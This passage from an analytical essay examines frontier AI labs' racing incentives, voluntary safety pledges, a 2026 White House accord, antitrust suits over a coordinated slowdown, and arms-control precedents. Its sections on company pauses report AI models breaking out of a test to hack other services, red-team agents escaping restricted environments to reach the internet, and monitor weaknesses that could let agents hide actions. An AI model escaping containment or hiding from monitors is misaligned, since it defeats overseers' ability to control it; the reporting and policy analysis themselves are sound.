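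The promise to match careful competitors is more useful, but if every company makes it, they can all keep it whether they are all careful or all careless, as in an assurance game. Each lab has to stay careful only while all the others do, so a single careless lab releases the rest from any obligation to delay.

Another difficulty, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. It hopes that companies will invest in showing each other what they do for safety, and that this will prevent an accidental race to the bottom. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

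In April 2025, OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

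OpenAI begins with safeguards and may loosen them when a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic promises further delay only when its rivals behave well. This difference matters if both restraint and racing can be stable, because companies that begin with restraint may never have a reason to abandon it. OpenAI's condition is also easier to observe, since anyone can see when a company releases a product. But a rival might release a dangerous system by mistake, or OpenAI might wrongly think that the rival's safeguards were weak. OpenAI must investigate and make a public announcement before it responds, which gives the rival time to correct the problem.

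### Promises made together

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the intolerable level.

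Companies found it much easier to publish safety frameworks than to bind themselves. All the leading American labs had frameworks by the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. It is less certain that the Seoul promise to stop will last. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because the company no longer commits to stopping when a careless rival is close behind. However, the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can also avoid a breach by changing them.

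The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
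- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and has any problems fixed.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company who makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes one page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing". The signatories accepted no penalties and no limit on speed, so a company can keep every commitment and still develop as fast as it can. The accord therefore leaves the race as fast as before in Gan's model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common auditor or shared testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves.

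Some competitors also did not sign the accord, including Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese company. This would be a serious gap if the accord limited the speed of development, because the signatories would slow down while their competitors did not. It matters less for internal controls, because a company benefits from fixing security holes in its own systems even if its competitors don't fix theirs.

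Officials met the companies on December 3 to agree on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX among them in place of xAI. The companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By January 31, 2027, they agreed to have minimum standards for their controls and to aim to have their board committees review compliance. These deadlines make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the White House's statement, as CNA reports it, attaches no consequence to missing them.

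Audits could still support a later agreement on speed if evaluators inside each company warned its rivals early that it was breaking away, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. The accord does not provide for this, because the auditors report to the company's own board, not its competitors. But once outsiders have access to a lab's records, having them also check the pace of training would be easier than setting up new audits from nothing. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

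### Companies that paused anyway

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then slowed several parts of its work. On August 7, it said it was delaying Astra, its next major model, because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Astra was not involved in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on its own model for such a reason, and noted that Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause only six months before. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

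Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The table shows what OpenAI stopped.

| What stopped | Reason | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | To secure the training systems and extend monitoring after the July attack | After two weeks |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | To set stricter safety and security requirements first | August 28 |
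| Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet in September | October 1, after 11 days |

These were partial stops. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued during the August pause. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because the risks of testing models inside the company grow as the models improve. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still holding back some smaller experiments when it restarted the large run. By early September, Astra was already second in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

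During the September pause, OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that the agents got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

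Outsiders could not fully confirm this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs. They published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

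Anthropic also held models back, starting with Mythos. By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was comparing the labs' behavior to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He pointed out that no formal agreement required the labs to slow down. Others might suspect that they were trying to shut out competitors, control spending before going public, or cope with a shortage of compute. Siegler thought they might simply be afraid of what they were seeing.

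The pauses disprove the simple prediction that no company will slow down while its rivals are racing. They fit better with the formal models, in which a racing lab accepts a delay if the added safety is worth the lost time. A company that has just discovered a weakness in its defenses can become much safer in two weeks. OpenAI also bore much of the danger itself, since another attack by its models could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. It had less reason to pause for dangers that would fall mainly on others.

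The sacrifice was also modest. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the median lead on Epoch's index, and some of its other work continued. The events of the summer don't show whether a company would stop for six months, or for a danger that had not yet caused an incident. They also don't show that the labs were responding to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about similar abilities in similar models, so they might have become more careful at the same time even if neither had been watching the other.

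### When an unenforced promise can hold

Even without legal penalties, a company can lose by breaking a promise if customers, employees or the public care about it. Suppose that both rivals in the contest for a prize of 100 have each promised to spend only 5, and that the first to break the promise loses 20 in goodwill. A rival that cheats by spending 25 then gets 38 instead of 58. Keeping the promise brings 45, so each will keep it as long as the other does.

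Whether a company keeps its promise depends largely on whether people accept the excuse that a rival broke its promise first. If they do, a company whose rival spends 25 loses no goodwill by spending the same, and gets 25 rather than the 12 it would get by holding back. The contest becomes an assurance game, in which each company holds back only if it is at least about two-thirds sure the other will too. If people accept no excuses, a company that follows its rival gets only 5, so it will hold back whatever the rival does. Anthropic's critics are in effect asking for this stricter norm, which would make promises more reliable but leave a company that kept its word against a careless rival with only 12.

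People can only punish a breach they can see. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, and the leading labs published theirs. Nobody outside Anthropic could say exactly when its models crossed a danger level, and Anthropic often couldn't either. The Charter's condition that a rival be "value-aligned" is even vaguer. The accord sets clear deadlines for modest requirements, and a company that hires an auditor on time may still do little with the auditor's advice.

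Companies also differ in how much they want to be first. Siegler notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Each company owns large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it profits if either wins. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this lowers their enmity, much as a promise to share profits would. But these statements are also easy to make because neither company is at the frontier, and both are still trying to build frontier models.

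The clearest effect of voluntary promises has been to provide a model for laws. Anthropic says that the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped shape early rules in California, New York and the European Union, which require developers to publish how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company can't escape these rules by pointing to a careless competitor, because the competitor has to follow them too. In Frank's terms, a norm has become a formal agreement that applies to all the rivals, at least where those governments have authority. But the agreement covers the part of the promises that companies were already keeping. The disclosure requirements don't include the pledge to stop, which could have made a company lose its place in the race.

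## The 2026 call to slow down together and the antitrust suit

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the frontier labs to slow down together, and the heads of three rivals publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic and the three rivals, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement. A joint slowdown would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause, because a careful company doesn't fall behind if its rivals hold back too. But competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking American antitrust law.

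### Earlier proposals

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, a large gain if everyone cooperates, a large loss if nobody does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, and a small gain for one that takes advantage of the others.

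The last four conditions correspond to the four payoffs in the numerical contest between two rivals. Trust alone doesn't help in that contest, because each side gains more by cheating a restrained rival than by showing restraint too. Askell and colleagues recommended joint research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting mistaken beliefs that discourage cooperation, but they did not propose a limit on speed.

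In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that companies stop together when tests reveal a danger. If a model failed a test, its developer would pause the work concerned and notify the other companies, which would pause similar work. They would all resume only once adequate precautions were in place. A company could then report a dangerous result without being overtaken by the companies it warned. But a rival far behind might have no similar work to pause, and could use the time to catch up.

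The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, submit to a single auditor whose findings would make them all pause, or pause because the law required it. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but warned that companies would have to avoid violating antitrust law. Compliance is easiest if each company decides on its own or if the law requires them all to pause.

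### From the employees' statement to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,171 signatures. Company leaders signed it too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that automation. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

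Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", but that is also true in an assurance game when trust is low. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. Common knowledge could be enough to start a slowdown in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would also need penalties.

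Schulman wanted the labs to begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body. Such a body could set terms for its member labs, as clubs and homeowners' associations do for their members. Its effect on the race would depend on whether a lab could ignore its standards, and whether the standards covered the speed of development as well as safety.

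Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, as AI systems increasingly helped build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that, within six to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

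His argument therefore rests more on a shared hazard than on positional waste. He didn't complain that the labs were spending too much to overtake each other. Competition matters to his argument because it increases the danger and puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage.

Two of his three steps concern companies in democratic countries. Each frontier lab would first give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. The labs would then coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments and could include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He likened this speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles.

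Amodei thought that regulation covering every American frontier lab would be the most effective way to slow down, since it would also bind labs that didn't want to. But laws take time, so he wanted the companies to start setting standards themselves. The evaluators would make it possible to verify what each company was doing, which is the role Fudenberg and Koh suggested for them.

### What the rivals accepted

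OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the labs needed to control the pace of frontier development and said his company would also adopt outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right". Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that Hassabis supported more coordination on safety. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

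Anthropic and OpenAI committed to outside evaluators but not to a limit on speed. The White House Accord later that month also provided for outside checks without limiting speed. Evaluators could detect a breach of such a limit, but the companies or a government would have to set one first.

Musk's version of pacing could make a limit harder to keep. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Customers would lose the benefits of new models, but much of the danger would remain because companies could still use the withheld models to build better ones. Rivals would also find it harder to see who was ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before progress becomes visible makes cheating more attractive.

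The evaluators also need enough independence to report bad news. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a critical opinion piece, says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A company that pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as one that pays its own accountants, because the evaluator can see a great deal but may hesitate to offend a large client.

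### Why antitrust law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements among competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

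Antitrust law rests on the presumption that customers benefit from rivalry, whereas Frank regarded much of what rivals spend to get ahead of each other as waste. Sabin wrote about antitrust and positional arms races in a 2007 article.

American college basketball shows how the conflict arises. Colleges bid against each other for coaches, though only one team can win each game. In the early 1990s, the National Collegiate Athletic Association capped the pay of some assistant coaches at $16,000 a year to reduce its members' costs. The coaches sued, and in 1998 a federal appeals court ruled against the cap, holding that lower costs alone could not justify it.

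A rule requiring hockey helmets is easier to defend, because teams in a league must agree on rules to play each other, while AI companies can sell their products without agreeing on anything.

When spending on a contest also benefits outsiders, a cap on that spending saves the rivals money but deprives their customers of some of those benefits. Frank's theory includes both effects, but an antitrust court would focus mainly on the customers' loss and give little weight to the rivals' savings.

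A shared hazard seems to provide a better defense because outsiders also gain when the danger falls, although the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price for contracts, claiming that competition would lead to shoddy and unsafe structures. The Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress. AI companies could reply that an AI system attacking other companies' computers is a very different problem from an engineer's low bid, but they would still be asking a court to accept that less competition makes the public safer.

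The government has also sued over the speed of innovation. In 1969, it accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce air pollution. The companies settled. The carmakers allegedly held back technology that protected the public, whereas a pacing agreement would hold back AI capabilities so that safeguards could catch up. But both kinds of agreement would limit how fast rivals improve their products.

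### The class action

The four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on September 18. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. Arab48 reports that they want to represent individual Americans who bought a paid plan for any of these services on or after September 12, the day of Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers get less for their money.

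Under American law, successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 worth of improvement a month, the companies would owe $360 million for each year. The loss would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe the models that the companies would have released without an agreement. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast.

In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. On September 14, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed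 the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that coordination began months before the essay. The statement is weak evidence of a private deal because it was a public request to the government. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation.

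The companies can also argue that they never reached an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and showing that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Musk's three words contain no speed, date or amount of compute, and Altman's clearest promise concerned evaluators. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs, but much depends on whether the companies discussed how fast to develop AI or only how to make it safe.

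The logic of the race may help the plaintiffs prove an agreement. Courts are more willing to infer one when a company acts against its own interest in a way that makes sense only if its rivals do the same. The July statement describes AI companies as being in that position. If slowing down alone is against each company's interest and several slow down at once, an agreement is an obvious explanation.

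Companies can also slow down together without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back because each sees what the other is doing and would match any increase in speed. American law generally permits competitors to watch and respond to each other as long as they decide separately. Companies may also slow down because they discover the same danger. OpenAI's August pauses, for instance, followed an attack by its own models and came before Amodei's essay.

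The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own. They ask for an order barring joint limits on development speed, compute and training, or release dates. In their view, the companies have tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Such an order would leave a careful company to choose between slowing down alone and keeping up, a choice that Anthropic found difficult.

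The court has not decided whether the companies made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had refused, in a procedural ruling, to let SpaceXAI separate itself.

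### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes a waiver that would let the labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such a waiver would be narrow because it covers one subject, but that subject is central to how the companies compete.

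Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the AI companies later asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, dismissed the request as "moat-digging". In business, a moat is an advantage that protects an established company from competitors.

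The objection has some force because the companies asking for restraint are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. Karpf agreed that unrestrained competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. At the price reported for Accenture, outside evaluation alone would cost $200 million a year. Few new companies could afford that, though a smaller lab might need a smaller team.

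Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its design. Suppose one lab's best model scores 160 on an index and another's scores 150. If each may gain only five points a year, the leader keeps its ten-point lead. If neither may go above 165 until safety improves, the second lab can catch up. The second rule is closer to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader gives up its lead. An antitrust exemption could therefore require limits tied to danger and bar companies from freezing their ranking or dividing up customers.

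The administration was also skeptical of the danger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". A government that holds this view has little reason to give up competition in exchange for restraint. The Supreme Court sent the engineers to Congress, and the companies would likewise need to persuade Congress that the shared danger is serious enough to justify an exception.

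### Sharing safety information and agreeing on speed

Altman argued that companies did not need an exemption or new legislation to start giving the public confidence in their safety. That is plausible for much of what they might do together. A lab that tells its rivals how to stop agents from escaping a test environment makes them safer without limiting what they can build. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could share information about cyber threats without raising serious antitrust concerns, provided the sharing was properly designed.

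Companies may still hesitate to cooperate when it is unclear what the law allows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes labs' concerns that working together could attract scrutiny, and cites Anthropic's request for guidance on permissible cooperation. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. An article in Lawfare proposes that the agencies restore and update such guidance and judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. It also suggests a safe-harbor law to protect companies that meet set conditions.

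The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust suits. Courts judge the ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture owe only actual damages if they lose a suit, instead of three times that amount. But the act doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, except where necessary to protect confidential information. Two labs could use it to study safety together, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement to train fewer models.

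In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent it. An agreement to pause would directly affect what companies produce, whatever its purpose. Some safety standards would have a similar effect. For example, if all the labs agreed to test each new model for six months, customers would wait six months for it, even though the agreement never mentioned speed. The labs would have a stronger defense if the tests had a clear technical purpose and each company could release its model once the model passed.

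Information about speed is especially awkward to share, because pacing requires each company to know how much compute its rivals use and how far their unreleased models have advanced, and competitors who exchange this information can use it to coordinate against customers. Evaluators could instead report to a government agency, which could publish general findings or warn of a breach without circulating business plans. This would reduce the legal risk but slow the response to cheating. Holland & Knight also lists trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties among the risks, so an antitrust exemption would not settle every legal question.

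### Limits imposed from outside

A court or legislature can restrain competitors without asking them to agree. On November 12, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. They use the executives' own words as evidence, as do the subscribers, who object instead to the companies slowing down together.

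An order covering all five would reduce the pressure on each to keep up with the others, though companies outside the case could go on as before. An order against one would give its rivals an advantage. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work on policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". For the same reason, a hockey player might vote for a helmet rule but refuse to wear a helmet alone, although a company can also use this argument to postpone any restraint.

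Amodei turned to legislation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for an AI law and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps toward them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei regards his five main elements as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would override state laws. Mowshowitz is less convinced by Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to encourage better safety practices, because the strategy also encourages Anthropic's rivals to build more powerful AI. A law that bound every American lab would reduce that pressure without an agreement among them, but it would leave foreign competitors free to continue.

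## Weapons treaties and the proposed treaty on AI

Only an agreement between governments could limit the whole frontier, including foreign labs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect human extinction if anyone uses current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They modeled much of the draft on arms treaties, but cautioned that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that it will work for AI. The arms treaties have a mixed record.

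### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It abstained when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on the plan that December, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

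Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. The American sequence required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while its rival was still armed, and the Soviet sequence required the United States to give up its monopoly before it could check what the Soviets were building. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons for AI and found that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical schemes, but that the support may be weak or cynical. A government loses little by endorsing international control if it knows that its rival will reject the terms.

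### Counting battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers, which are much harder to hide. The United States, Britain and Japan capped the total tonnage of these ships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, and France and Italy accepted lower caps. The five powers exchanged inventories, and a table in the treaty named the ships they had to scrap. Like the cap in the contest between two rivals, the treaty saved them all money without changing how they ranked in naval strength.

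The treaty also limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit their number. The navies were soon building cruisers up to the size limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers for the three largest navies, but Japan resented its lower ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The limits lapsed two years later. Rivals who still want to be ahead will invest in whatever a treaty leaves out, which for AI would most obviously be better algorithms.

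### Missiles and inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their missiles in 1972, when the SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both sides put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Since the Cold War* (2009), the treaty arbitrarily assigned a number of warheads to each missile or bomber, so counting the vehicles also gave a figure for the warheads.

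Satellites could not see inside factories, so the two countries also admitted inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned most missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of factories that had made these missiles, weigh the larger vehicles that left and x-ray some of them, but they could not go inside. Under START I, the two countries shared data from missile test flights and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

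Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for nuclear treaties. They detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned missile. But detection did not always save the treaty. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile the treaty banned.

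Weaker inspection systems missed more violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, at first concentrated on sites that governments declared, and it repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections, so governments strengthened them considerably.

### A ban without inspections

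The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit to the program until 1992.

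The United States had ended its own offensive program in 1969, so the Soviet Union was not responding to American cheating. But Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet program, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly running one too. An unverified ban can fail this way even when both sides would prefer to keep it, because neither can show the other that it is complying.

### Why such treaties are rare

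It is puzzling that states have signed so few treaties with serious inspections if arms races waste money and inspections have worked. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see, such as where its missiles are, may also help its enemy attack it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, both will keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

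This helps explain why SALT I came first. Satellites were already photographing the launchers, so the agreement revealed little new. Similarly, INF inspectors at the factory gates could check for banned missiles without learning how the factory worked.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applied similar reasoning to technologies with both military and civilian uses. The harder it is for an outsider to tell the two uses apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. Close inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology has spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. Agreements are therefore hardest to reach when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread.

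AI is hard to limit by treaty because the same chips can run a chatbot or help plan airstrikes, and they sit in data centers that serve thousands of customers. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by limiting large-scale training for everyone, so inspectors need to tell training from other work but not military uses from civilian ones. However, civilian developers would have to stop large-scale training too.

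### What the draft treaty would limit

The draft is meant to halt progress toward superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would form its executive council, and each could veto any decision.

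The limits apply to training compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of models that existed before the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

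The ban applies to training above a low compute threshold. By Epoch's speculative estimate, xAI used 500 times that threshold to train Grok 4, and even DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, used three times the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

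*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specified amount of compute. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, and the two highest limits, at 10²⁷, are a thousand times greater. The other four proposals, including a 2025 Oxford Martin School report by Harack and colleagues on verification, leave the limit open.

To enforce its limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks in advance. Private owners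 could keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely.

The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data center, and could cap annual production. In Gan's model, growth in compute makes a pause harder to keep, and the cap would slow that growth. Countries outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

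### How the draft would enforce its limits

If one member suspects another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must allow access within 24 hours. If there has been a violation, the council can demand closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

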